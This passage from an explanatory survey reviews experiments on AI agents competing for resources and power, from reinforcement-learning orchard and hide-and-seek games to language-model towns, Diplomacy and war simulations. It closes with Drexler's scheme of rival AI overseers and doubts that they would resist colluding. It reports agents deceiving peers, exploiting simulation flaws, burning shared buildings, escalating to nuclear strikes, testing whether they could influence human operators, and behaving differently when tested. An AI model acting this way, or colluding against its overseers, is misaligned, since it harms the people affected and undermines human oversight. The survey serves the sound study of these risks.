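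Leibo and colleagues also made peaceful and aggressive agents play each other. Most versions of Gathering that posed a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, in which an agent has two reasons to tag its rival: to take all the apples from a peaceful rival, and to avoid being the only peaceful one. Two agents that keep tagging each other each get some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never tags an aggressive rival gets none.

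### Twelve agents and one orchard

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which reuses Gathering, notes that apples in the game grow back no matter how many the agents pick, so tagging only wastes time for the pair as a whole. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies a resource that agents can destroy. An apple has a 10% chance per step of growing back if more than four others remain nearby, a 1% chance if one or two remain, and no chance if none do. If the agents strip a patch completely, it stays bare until the game ends after 1,000 steps. One hit with the beam removes an agent for 25 steps, again without rewarding the shooter.

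A single agent on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples. Twelve agents on a large map went through three phases:

1. For about 900 games, they wandered around and picked what they found. Tagging brought them no benefit, and they soon stopped doing it.
2. They then became so good at picking that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
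3. From about game 1,500, they learned to tag each other, at first only when apples were very scarce and later when there were plenty. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

The harvest recovered because tagging kept some agents out of play, leaving fewer to pick the apples. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the game ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern in a later version of the game, where the apples last because agents exclude competitors, not because they limit their own harvesting.

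Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to occupy a small territory, drive the others out and harvest sustainably inside it. The other eleven used up most of the apples elsewhere, and each collected less than the agent with the beam.

Next, they gave every agent the beam again and divided the map with walls. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region had denser apples that grew back faster. On maps with several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage. A lead therefore lasted only when the leader could guard a region that was unusually productive. For AI agents, a large data centre might be such a territory.

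Late in training, an agent did better with a policy that used the beam than with one that didn't, however many others used it, so all twelve would tag in equilibrium. But the average harvest was highest with five taggers and seven peaceful agents. Some exclusion protected the orchard, but competition led the agents to tag well beyond that amount. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), which still uses this game, also describes excessive tagging as reducing what the group can produce.

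These agents had few alternatives to tagging. People who share a fishery can negotiate quotas, build a consensus or take a dispute to an official, but Perolat and colleagues point out that their agents could do none of this. The experiment shows what happens when rivals cannot reach the kind of bargain Fearon describes.

### Locking away the tools

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an area with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could drag an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked it could unlock it. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each game. The hiders then earned 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if any seeker saw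 one, and the seekers earned the opposite. Agents received no points for using objects.

| Games played, roughly | New strategy |
|---|---|
| from the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers use a ramp to jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them before building |
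| 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| later | Hiders lock every spare box before building |

The hiders had no use for the ramps but locked them to stop the seekers from using them, a clear case of control-seeking. A lock lasts for the rest of the game, so the other team can't regain the power it loses. Baker and colleagues expected ramp locking to be the last stage, but the seekers found a way around it, and the hiders responded by locking up much more than before.

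Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Smaller teams often ran out of time. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes.

In a variant of the game, three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, who couldn't move for the first half. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large wall around the food. After much more training, the hiders instead pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The hiders' reward depended only on the food, and confining the seekers was an efficient way to protect it, presumably because it took fewer boxes than enclosing the food.

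Hide-and-seek is weaker evidence than the apple games about whether agents come into conflict at all, because Baker and colleagues made it a constant-sum game, so the teams had no common interest to protect. They also gave the hiders a head start, which made striking first both possible and safe. The experiment does show how far a contest can escalate once agents are in one, though this depended on the surroundings. Baker and colleagues thought their simulated world probably allowed no more than six stages, and without walls, agents playing one against one reached only two.

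The agents also found flaws in the simulation. They could ride on boxes only because they could push themselves along without touching the ground, and some hiders escaped by moving out of the play area behind a shield of boxes. People who want to limit what agents can seize would have to find such flaws before the agents do.

### Fines, envy and guilt

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) asked whether agents that care about inequality would share better. Five agents played a version of the orchard game in which firing the beam deducted 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. Agents that cared only about their own apples still overharvested.

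Hughes and colleagues gave some agents a different reward. With N agents, an agent's reward became

own points − (α / (N − 1)) × (total amount by which others are ahead) − (β / (N − 1)) × (total amount by which it is ahead of others).

A high α makes an agent envious and a high β makes it guilty. Suppose one agent has 15 points and the other four have 10 each. For an envious agent with 10 points, α = 5 and β = 0, the situation is worth 10 − (5/4) × 5 = 3.75. If it fines the leader, it has 9 points, three others are 1 point ahead of it, and the situation is worth 9 − (5/4) × 3 = 5.25. It therefore imposes the fine, although this makes it poorer. (In the actual game, agents compared recent rewards, with older ones gradually fading.)

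One envious agent among the five was enough to stop the others from destroying the orchard. But the fines wasted much of what the group had gained, since each one reduced the group's total by the equivalent of 51 apples.

Envy did not help in a second game, Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody leaves the field to clean a polluted river. A fine can discourage an agent from taking too much, but it doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive. Guilt worked better. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river and the whole group did well. But nearly all the agents had to be guilty, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. In both games, the penalty for inequality had to come at the right moment, because agents didn't connect a late penalty with what they had done.

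So a small minority can police a population, but only with heavy losses and only against some kinds of misconduct. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents that punish others have reason to spare each other, for fear of retaliation. If so, fines would fall mainly on agents that don't retaliate.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let every agent see who punished whom. The agents learned to predict which behaviour the group disapproved of and had a built-in motive to punish it. Shared norms emerged without a central authority. But because these agents punish whatever the group already punishes, they could help enforce a harmful norm as readily as a useful one.

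### Agents that anticipate each other's learning

An agent can also take into account that its rival is still learning. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method for this. Write x for the first agent's policy and y for the second's. An ordinary learner changes x to increase its reward V(x, y). The new kind of learner instead increases

V(x, y + Δy(x)),

where Δy(x) is the change that the second agent is about to make in response to x. The first agent thus chooses its behaviour partly for what it will teach the other.

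In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents of this kind learned to play tit for tat, according to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022). Each usually held back if the other had just held back and attacked if the other had just attacked. With the same payoffs as before (3 each for peace, 5 for a lone attacker, 0 for its victim), a single attack on a tit-for-tat agent gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round. An agent therefore does better by keeping the peace if its discount factor is above 2/3.

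A long horizon favours peace here because a victim playing tit for tat can retaliate in the next round. In Gathering, it favoured tagging because a tagged agent can't retaliate while it is out of the game. Far-sighted agents therefore have reason to keep the peace with rivals that could still respond after an attack. They have reason to attack when doing so would leave their rivals unable to respond, as a seizure of control would.

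### Pecking orders and unequal strength

In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 separate populations of six agents. In each game, the agents met in random pairs, and each could insist or yield. Both got 0 if both yielded and −10 if both insisted. If only one insisted, it got 5 and the other got −2. Each agent knew only which opponent it was facing.

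The populations settled into stable pecking orders. The agents all started with the same abilities, so their ranks were arbitrary, and the 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a loop, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. When Rachum and colleagues made it harder for agents to recognise each other, the hierarchies became weaker.

The payoffs explain why most agents would accept such an order. If agents could not tell each other apart, each would insist about 38% of the time in equilibrium and get −0.77 per meeting on average. In a hierarchy without loops, the average is 1.5, because fights stop. Even the second-lowest agent gets −0.6, so only the lowest, with −2, is worse off than without a hierarchy. That agent doesn't rebel, because insisting against an opponent that always insists would bring it −10. A population of rivals can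 therefore be peaceful and still leave one party permanently at the bottom. If humans were that party, they might find the hierarchy very hard to change.

Replacing agents didn't remove the hierarchy either. When Rachum and colleagues put two experienced agents together with four beginners, the beginners took over the ranks of the agents they had replaced. A median of 80% of the relationships among the beginners matched the old ones, compared with 50% expected by chance. Rachum and colleagues suggest that agents that anticipate each other's learning might even train others to yield to them.

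The agents in these games wanted apples or points, and dominance was a means to get them. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, instead gave agents power itself as a goal, in the form of empowerment (an agent's influence over its own future). Other agents' actions count as noise. In the simplest case,

empowerment = ½ ln(1 + own influence / (background noise + others' influence)).

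If an agent's influence is 8 and the background noise is 1, its empowerment is 1.10 with no rival and 0.35 with a rival whose influence is 7. An agent can therefore raise its empowerment by gaining influence or by reducing its rival's influence.

In the first test, two pendulums hung side by side with their tips joined by an elastic cord, and each agent could turn only its own. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the other down through the cord. When the agents had similar strength, neither could hold the other down, so both could get upright together, although each usually had less empowerment than an agent that dominated. The coalition models similarly predict that evenly matched agents will share power. When the agent on the right tried to increase its partner's empowerment instead of its own, the partner needed far less strength to get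 upright.

In the second test, 125 agents of equal ability flew in a flock where each tended to turn in the same direction as its neighbours. Without empowerment as a goal, they all ended up flying the same way and lost most of their individual control. With it, they split into two streams flying in opposite directions, and no agent dominated. The agents calculated their moves from known physics and didn't learn from experience. Each assumed that the others would do nothing, so it could not plan for a rival's response.

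An agent can take power from others without seeking it for itself. When Yang and colleagues gave an AI assistant the ability to freeze a bystander, the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander rose from 58% to 96% if it inferred the user's goal. The share hardly changed if the assistant tried to maximise the user's empowerment. Sometimes the assistant did harm by doing nothing. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it because the user had nothing to gain from that.

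The newer studies qualify the results from the apple games. Scarcity gives agents a motive to exclude others, but unequal strength can lead to domination even when there is no food to fight over, and agents with a different objective can have the power to exclude others and mostly not use it. Scarcity still matters for more modern agents. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), populations of language-model agents overloaded a scarce resource more often if they learned by reinforcement, but overload was close to zero when the resource was plentiful. This result measures crowding, not attempts to exclude others.

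None of these experiments tested scarcity caused by a population's own growth. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a world in which agents can attack, reproduce and pass on genes. It predicts, so far without results, that related agents will help each other while food is plentiful and favour their closest relatives as the population nears the limit the world can feed.

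### What an attack costs in these games

In the apple games, a tagged agent always comes back, so keeping one rival out of a 1,000-step orchard game would take about 40 tags. If a single tag lasted for the remaining 900 steps, the agent in the first row of the Gathering example would gain 45 apples instead of 1.25, for the same 0.5 apples of effort. The experiments may therefore understate the appeal of an attack that works permanently. But they also leave out most of the risk, because an agent that misses with its beam loses only a moment. In the attack condition, failure (L) is thus worth almost as much as not trying (Q), and the games provide little evidence about whether the threat of destruction would deter a seizure.

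The agents in Gathering and the orchard also had no concept of control. Each was a small neural network that turned a picture of the nearby cells into one of eight moves, and it fired its beam because doing so had led to reward in similar positions. So control-seeking requires neither a plan nor a desire for power. But an agent that has learned to use the beam can't look for another way to keep a rival from the apples, because its designers decided in advance what it could do and take.

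The designers also made every apple worth 1 point, so an agent always gained by collecting more. An agent that needed only ten apples would have had much less reason to guard an orchard. We can't learn from these games whether AI agents in the real world will also always want more, because that depends on how people train them.

These studies also don't isolate the effect of having more rivals. Gathering always had two agents, the fining games always had five, and Perolat and colleagues also changed the map when they went from one agent to twelve. Adding agents to a fixed orchard leaves less food for each, which would by itself encourage tagging. To find out whether rivals restrain or provoke each other, researchers would have to add agents while keeping the supply of apples per agent the same.

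## What societies of language-model agents do

Unlike the agents in the apple games, language models can negotiate, make promises and plan ahead, and they have learned from a huge amount of human writing about rivalry and power. Since 2023, researchers have put groups of them in simulated communities. In every round, software gives each model a written account of its situation, its recent memories and the moves open to it. The model replies with a move and often a message to the others. Nobody trains the models for the game, so their behaviour comes from their earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

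### Twenty-five residents and three factories

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a community of 25 residents, all played by GPT-4o, who can kill each other and take over each other's workplaces. Each resident starts with 7 to 9 units of cash, needs about 1 per day, and dies if it can't pay. It can work, explore, give money away, pay to bring in a new resident, attack another resident, or propose that its factory absorb another.

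A factory with capacity C and n workers produces

C / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

units a day, which the workers share equally. The three factories have a combined capacity of 25. If they were equally large and the residents spread out evenly, they would produce about 16.7 units a day, while the residents need about 25. If one factory absorbed the other two and everybody worked there, it would produce 24.9. A takeover can therefore save the community from starvation, even if the resident behind it only wants more control. The formula also means that in any one factory, each worker's share rises whenever a colleague dies.

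An attacker that has d units more than its target succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), so the chance is 50% against an equal and 88% against a target with 2 units fewer. A successful attacker takes all the victim's cash, and the victim is permanently eliminated. An attacker loses nothing if it fails, so apart from the risk of revenge, failing (L) is worth as much as not trying (Q), and the threshold p\* in the attack condition is zero. A resident with 8 units that attacks an equal can expect to gain 4, enough to live on for four days.

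Under rules like these, the residents' cooperation is more surprising than their attacks. When Zhang and colleagues did not alter GPT-4o's values, about nine in ten of the acts they classed as either cooperation or betrayal were cooperation.

They then added a short paragraph to the prompts that strengthened or suppressed one of ten basic human values, such as benevolence, tradition or power. They ran each condition three times and had GPT-5 count several kinds of behaviour in the logs. One of these, power-seeking, is close to control-seeking and was defined as trying to gain control or wealth beyond what a resident needed for short-term survival. An attack would count as power-seeking if the attacker was rich, but as self-preservation if the attacker was starving.

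Residents that valued power sought more of it, and they betrayed and deceived each other more often. The cooperative share of their acts fell from 0.9 to 0.7, but the number of cooperative acts tended to rise, probably because residents that seek power also seek allies. In one log, resident 15 invited resident 0 to join an attack on resident 13, and then attacked resident 0.

Suppressing a value could also endanger the whole community. Zhang and colleagues estimated how many residents a community could lose from its stable size before it slid towards collapse:

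| Change to half the residents | Residents it could lose |
|---|---|
| none | 19.0 |
| reject benevolence | 5.4 |
| reject power | 11.2 |
| reject tradition | 21.4 |

Communities whose members rejected power were more fragile than communities that were left alone. The members guarded equality so carefully that they had little reason to expand, and their populations kept shrinking.

These results are better evidence of how certain characters interact than of GPT-4o's own inclinations, because the residents' instructions made power-seeking likely. The prompt's paragraph on power instructed residents to pursue authority and dominance, and another line, in capital letters, ordered them not to act out of character. The prompt also explained that cash helps to win fights, and its first sample message invited the recipient to join an attack.

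In a further test, Zhang and colleagues raised both the number of residents and the maximum output to 100, so the supply per agent stayed the same. The apple games lacked this comparison. Benevolent communities again held steady or grew, while those without benevolence declined. But the published results for this test cover population size, not the number of attacks, so we can't tell whether individual residents became more aggressive when they had more rivals.

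### Earlier struggles for survival

Zhang and colleagues drew some of their residents' possible actions from a 2025 experiment by Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami. The experiment adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents roam a grid in search of sugar. Its agents were language models that could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack, and they died when their energy ran out. When energy was plentiful, they shared it and reproduced without being told to. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked in more than 80% of cases.

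Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch a treasure behind a deadly poison zone. Obedience fell from 100% without the poison to 33% with it. Their models had no instructions to value power, so their study is better evidence than the factory study that scarcity alone can cause conflict between language models. Leibo and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Gathering, where agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly.

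*Artificial Leviathan* (2024), another forerunner, by Gordon Dai and colleagues, modelled Thomas Hobbes's theory that people without a government would fight until they submitted to a ruler. The agents began by robbing each other and ended up at peace under one absolute sovereign, a unipolar outcome that the weaker agents accepted. But language models are trained on text about Hobbes, so the agents may have recognised the scenario.

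### Restraint in small and large groups

Agents have less reason to attack if they can share a resource peacefully without destroying it. GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether they can. In its best-known scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so each agent can safely catch 10 tonnes a month from a full lake. The agents talk between catches, and a run lasts up to twelve months.

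In GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, language-model agents fish from a shared lake. Most of the 15 models tested emptied it, and even the best kept the resource from running out in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to the agents' inability to work out how the group's catch would affect the lake later. The agents did better when they could talk, and better still when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. The agents could not attack each other, so GovSim shows that peaceful sharing can fail badly, but not whether agents would then turn to force.

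Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested much larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had models write strategies in words and then turn them into code, instead of asking a model for every move. They told Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write half of the strategies for the good of the group and half for the agent's own good. This produced 9,216 strategies for three games of 20 rounds each.

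They then simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that followed one of the strategies. Users tended to copy the model and the attitude of others whose assistants had earned more. The table shows the population after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. An outcome of 0% is the worst a group could achieve, and 100% is the best.

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Outcome, groups of 4 | Outcome, groups of 64 |
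|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The harvesting game shows why larger groups did much worse. The full stock is 4 units per agent, whatever the group's size. A restrained agent takes 2 units from a full stock and a greedy one takes 4. In a group of four, one greedy agent leaves the next round's stock 16% lower. In a group of 64, it leaves the stock less than 1% lower, so it bears little of the damage it does.

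Adding agents made sharing collapse even though the supply per agent stayed the same. In the attack condition, this lowers Q for everybody. However, these agents couldn't talk, punish anyone or see who had been greedy, so the experiment only covers populations that have no way to restrain their members. Half of the strategies also came from a request to be selfish.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, obtained a more hopeful result with Gemini Pro. In their first game, two agents bid for a network's capacity, and each gets a share proportional to its bid. The whole capacity is worth 2 to either agent. In the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5, split the capacity and earn 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1, they still split it but earn 0.9 each.

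When the prompt told the agents to care only about the current round, they played the equilibrium. When it told them to maximise their total profit over several rounds, they changed their bids slowly and cautiously. They cooperated when the prompt also explained that lower bids would help both of them, and advised them to signal with a low bid and punish a rival that took advantage. One agent that bid 0.1 against its rival's 0.2 repeated its low bid in the next round, because it was already earning 0.57 instead of 0.5 and expected its rival to lower its bid too.

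Yao and colleagues conclude that language models tend to cooperate more than the equilibrium predicts if they get the chance. But the prompt gave these agents most of the plan. In games with more than two agents, they came close to the best joint outcome if they could see each other's bids, but not if they saw only the total. That fits the poor results of the anonymous groups that Willis and colleagues studied.

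The low bids also cut the payment to the network's owner from 1 to 0.2, so the owner could see the agents' cooperation as collusion.

### Ten agents in each of five towns

The most widely reported of these experiments gave its agents far more freedom. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe five simulated towns that their company, Emergence AI, set up to run for fifteen days. Each town had ten agents, more than 40 places to visit and over 120 possible actions, including theft, assault and arson. Agents needed credits to restore their energy and died if it ran out. They could also pass laws, create new agents or remove existing ones if 70% of all agents agreed.

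The towns had the same ten characters and rules, and differed only in the models that played the characters. The crime counts in the table come from Emergence AI's article for general readers, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The other figures come from the paper.

| Town | Crimes | Alive at the end | New articles in the constitution | False pleas of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
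| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 | 7 |

Emergence AI ran each town "several times" but does not say how many. The company says the general pattern was the same each time, though the figures varied. Its published figures all come from one run per town.

The count for the mixed town is also uncertain. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, not 352, and neither account explains the difference. The paper attributes 56 fires to an agent called Flora in one place and 28 in another. The contrast between Claude's town and Gemini's is too large for errors of this size to erase, but the exact figures are unreliable.

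Survival had little to do with violence, because agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote. Gemini's town had the most crime, but none of its agents died. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they did too little to earn energy and all died within seven days.

Nor was the most peaceful town the most honest. The last column counts messages in which an agent claimed to have no credits and asked others for some, although the town's records showed that it had credits. Akkil and colleagues found most of these in the town without crime. (One lie told to five neighbours counts as five, so there were fewer separate episodes than the numbers suggest.)

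The prompts in every town encouraged agents to cause trouble. Agents had a need for "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating people among the ways to satisfy it, though it also said that physical violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", if necessary through physical confrontation. The intelligence specialist's instructions included "Take what you can". Since all the towns used the same prompts, these instructions can't explain why Claude's agents never attacked and Gemini's attacked constantly. But they make the totals poor estimates of how often such models would attack without encouragement.

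### The alliance in the mixed town

Gemini played three characters in the mixed town, Grok three, Claude two and GPT-5-mini two. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 (91%) of the 237 violations in the paper's count.

A column on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *让5个AI文明自己活15天，Claude建成了乌托邦，Grok四天团灭。* (2026), presents the story of two agents, Flora and Mira, as a seizure of power. In its account, they declared themselves romantic partners and shared memories. On the fourth day, three other agents ran out of energy after a change in economic policy, and Mira called their deaths a successful purge. On the fifth day, Flora burned down the town hall and the library, and Mira burned down the police station. The two then ruled the town through arson, theft and violence until the remaining agents drafted a law to expel them.

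The company's own accounts confirm the violence but contain no report of an alliance taking power. The available figures suggest that Flora and Mira terrorised the town without governing it. The mixed town cast more votes than any other, but only about half were in favour, so nobody had the majority needed to pass laws at will. A burned building was also usable again after four hours. This was not a successful seizure of power, in the sense of power that others can no longer take back.

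The attempt to expel Flora and Mira looks like a balancing coalition that used votes instead of force. Expulsion required 70% of the vote, which the other agents could reach without the pair as long as at least seven agents were alive. With six alive, it would take five votes, so the pair could block it by voting together. Each death among their opponents therefore brought them closer to a veto.

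Their alliance eventually broke down, and Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. According to Emergence AI, Mira wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". This is a poor model for how a balancing coalition could restrain an AI that wants to stay in power, because the coalition succeeded when one of its targets voted against itself.

Other attempts to build alliances mostly failed. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, only two vote deals went through, and no agent carried out a bribe.

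### Whether mixing models spread aggression

Emergence AI highlighted its Claude agents, which committed no crimes in their own town but used intimidation and theft in the mixed one. The company suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours.

The paper's log supports a narrower claim. One of the two Claude agents, Kade, committed three violations in 4,122 actions, and the other committed none. All three came on the tenth day and targeted Flora, which had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and then stole from it twice. Nobody had burned Kade's home in the all-Claude town, so we don't know whether Kade had picked up new norms or would have retaliated from the start if provoked.

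The other models changed as well:

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |

If each model had behaved in the mixed town as it did in its own, the same number of actions would have produced about 385 violations instead of 237. On these figures, mixing models reduced aggression overall, and most of the reduction came from Grok.

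Akkil and colleagues think the calmer majority may have restrained the Grok agents. Another possible explanation is that violence spread in the Grok town because victims retaliated, and a Grok agent in the mixed town had fewer neighbours who would hit back. In the Grok town's log, the intelligence specialist punched the conflict mediator, who punched back within the same minute, and little more than an hour later other agents had moved on to threats and theft. The difference may also come from the characters Grok played, which were all ten in its own town but only three in the mixed one, not including the conflict mediator. With one published run per town, we can't separate these explanations.

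The average also doesn't reflect the damage to the mixed town, where two aggressive agents were enough to keep burning down the shared buildings even though most agents were peaceful. Mixing models can make the typical agent calmer while making it more likely that at least one model in the population is dangerous.

### Balancing and betrayal in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy resembles the coalition models more closely than any of these communities does. Seven powers compete for 34 supply centres in Europe, and the first to hold 18 wins. Players negotiate in private, without binding promises, then write down their moves and reveal them all at once. When one player gets close to 18, the others must work together to stop it, though each would also like to win.

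In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate system for planning moves in the board game Diplomacy. It played 40 online games against people, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Meta had tried to make it largely honest, but Peter Park and colleagues later found that it had planned at least one betrayal in advance. Playing France, it agreed with Germany to attack England, and then promised England protection. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that it was ready to attack.

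In 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every had 18 general-purpose language models play Diplomacy, seven at a time, in 15 games. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when OpenAI's o3 organised a secret coalition against it. The coalition needed Claude Opus 4, which had been Gemini's ally, and o3 persuaded it to join by proposing a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. The coalition stopped Gemini, and o3 then betrayed Claude and won.

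So language models can recognise a dangerous leader and form an alliance in time, without the delay that has often made balancing among states fail. But in this game, balancing only changed who won. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, an agent refuses to help an ally who would expel it next. Claude either failed to look that far ahead or believed a promise it shouldn't have. A population in which some agents are much easier to deceive than others may be less stable than the coalition models suggest.

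Games like Diplomacy are better evidence of whether agents can deceive than of whether they are inclined to. Players compete for a fixed number of supply centres, and they all know that betrayal is part of the game. An agent that lies in Diplomacy may be no more dishonest elsewhere than a person who bluffs at poker.

### Escalation in simulated crises

Agents have more freedom to keep the peace in simulated wars between nations. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models control eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. In each run, one model played all eight countries and could choose actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. They tested five models in three scenarios, running each model ten times per scenario.

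All five models escalated, often suddenly, even in the scenario that began without a conflict. They tended to build up their armies in response to each other, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Some of their stated reasons were about deterrence or the advantage of striking first. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

Newer and more capable models have not escalated less. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), and no model ever surrendered or fully gave in. Those crises had only two sides, so no third party could join the weaker one. Rivera and colleagues' simulations did include third parties, but the models still escalated.

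The crisis games therefore fit the security dilemma better than the theory of balancing. A model tends to arm its own country when another country arms itself. However, fiction and history books describe many crises that led to war and give little space to the far more numerous ones that did not. A model that continues a crisis the way such stories usually do will escalate, regardless of what it would do if it controlled a real army.

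### How far role-play explains the results

Much of the aggression in these studies may be role-play. The prompts supply characters, shortages and weapons, and language models are good at recognising what kind of story a prompt sets up. But agents also attacked often in Chupilkin's much barer game, so aggression does not require a dramatic setting.

An agent that is only playing a role would also be dangerous if it had real tools. Companies already give their agents roles and tell them to succeed. An agent playing a ruthless negotiator can ruin a real competitor, whether or not it has any lasting desire for power. The experiments are therefore useful evidence of what instructions can bring out in a model, but weaker evidence of what it would do under neutral instructions.

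Models may also behave differently because they know that someone is testing them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. The agents in Emergence AI's towns didn't have to guess, because their prompts identified them as AI agents in a place called Emergence World. Mira began to experiment on the human operators, testing whether its posts on the town's billboard could influence them.

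This knowledge could bias the results in either direction. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may attack more freely. One that suspects it is in a safety test may behave better than usual, in which case a peaceful town is weaker evidence than a violent one.

Small samples are a more ordinary problem, because long simulations are expensive. The factory study alone used more than a billion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Even if a community collapses in all three runs of one condition and in none of the three runs of another, chance alone would produce a split that clean one time in ten. To tell a collapse rate of 40% from one of 60%, researchers would need about a hundred runs of each condition. Willis and colleagues managed that many because their agents were short programs that no longer needed a language model to play.

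## Using rival AI systems to watch one another

Most agents in those simulations had no duty to report one another, but developers could give their agents one. Under mutual oversight, AI systems check and report on other AI systems. An agent that expects a rival to expose it has a lower chance of success and more to lose, so it is less likely to meet the attack condition. Mutual oversight fails if the overseers all miss the same faults, or if they collude, meaning they cooperate against the interests of the people who set them to compete or to watch one another.

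### Drexler's proposal

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the best-known case for such an arrangement. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people can get trustworthy answers from a group of AI systems without trusting any of them individually. He assumed that each system might be superintelligent, have undesirable goals and be willing to lie. People would get honest answers because of how they arranged the systems, and he listed the conditions that matter:

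| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | few have to take part | many have to take part |
| Effect of one defector | the others can carry on | the whole scheme collapses |
| Origins and goals | they are similar | they differ or conflict |
| Communication | any two systems can talk | information flows through a few controlled channels |
| Decisions | they repeat, and everyone sees them | each happens once, with little visible to others |
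| Knowledge | everyone knows all of the above | systems know little about their situation |

Drexler thinks developers have ordinary reasons to choose the right-hand column. They get better answers when several different systems compete to propose them and others earn rewards for finding faults. They get steadier results from a fixed model that treats every problem as new. Such a model also can't return a favour, because it doesn't remember receiving one. Trained agents playing tit for tat cooperated only because they remembered each other's last move, and Drexler wants overseers to have no such memory.

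If 20 overseers each have a 90% chance of joining a conspiracy and decide independently, the chance that all 20 join is about 12%. If they are copies that always decide alike, that chance is 90%.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay that reprints this argument, Drexler describes how people could use the same approach to carry out large projects. Competing systems would propose plans and criticise them. People would choose a plan, advised by other systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents would execute the plan in small steps, while separate systems monitored the budget, the schedule and compliance with the law and reported to people. None of these systems would need the freedom or the range of abilities that seizing control requires.

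### Whether capable systems would cooperate anyway

Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligences to ally against humans, doubts that any such design would work. He replied to Drexler that it would be arrogant to expect 20 systems much smarter than their designers to betray each other if all 20 could do better by cooperating. They wouldn't need to have similar goals or even to communicate. Each could predict what systems like the others would probably do, and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to cooperate too.

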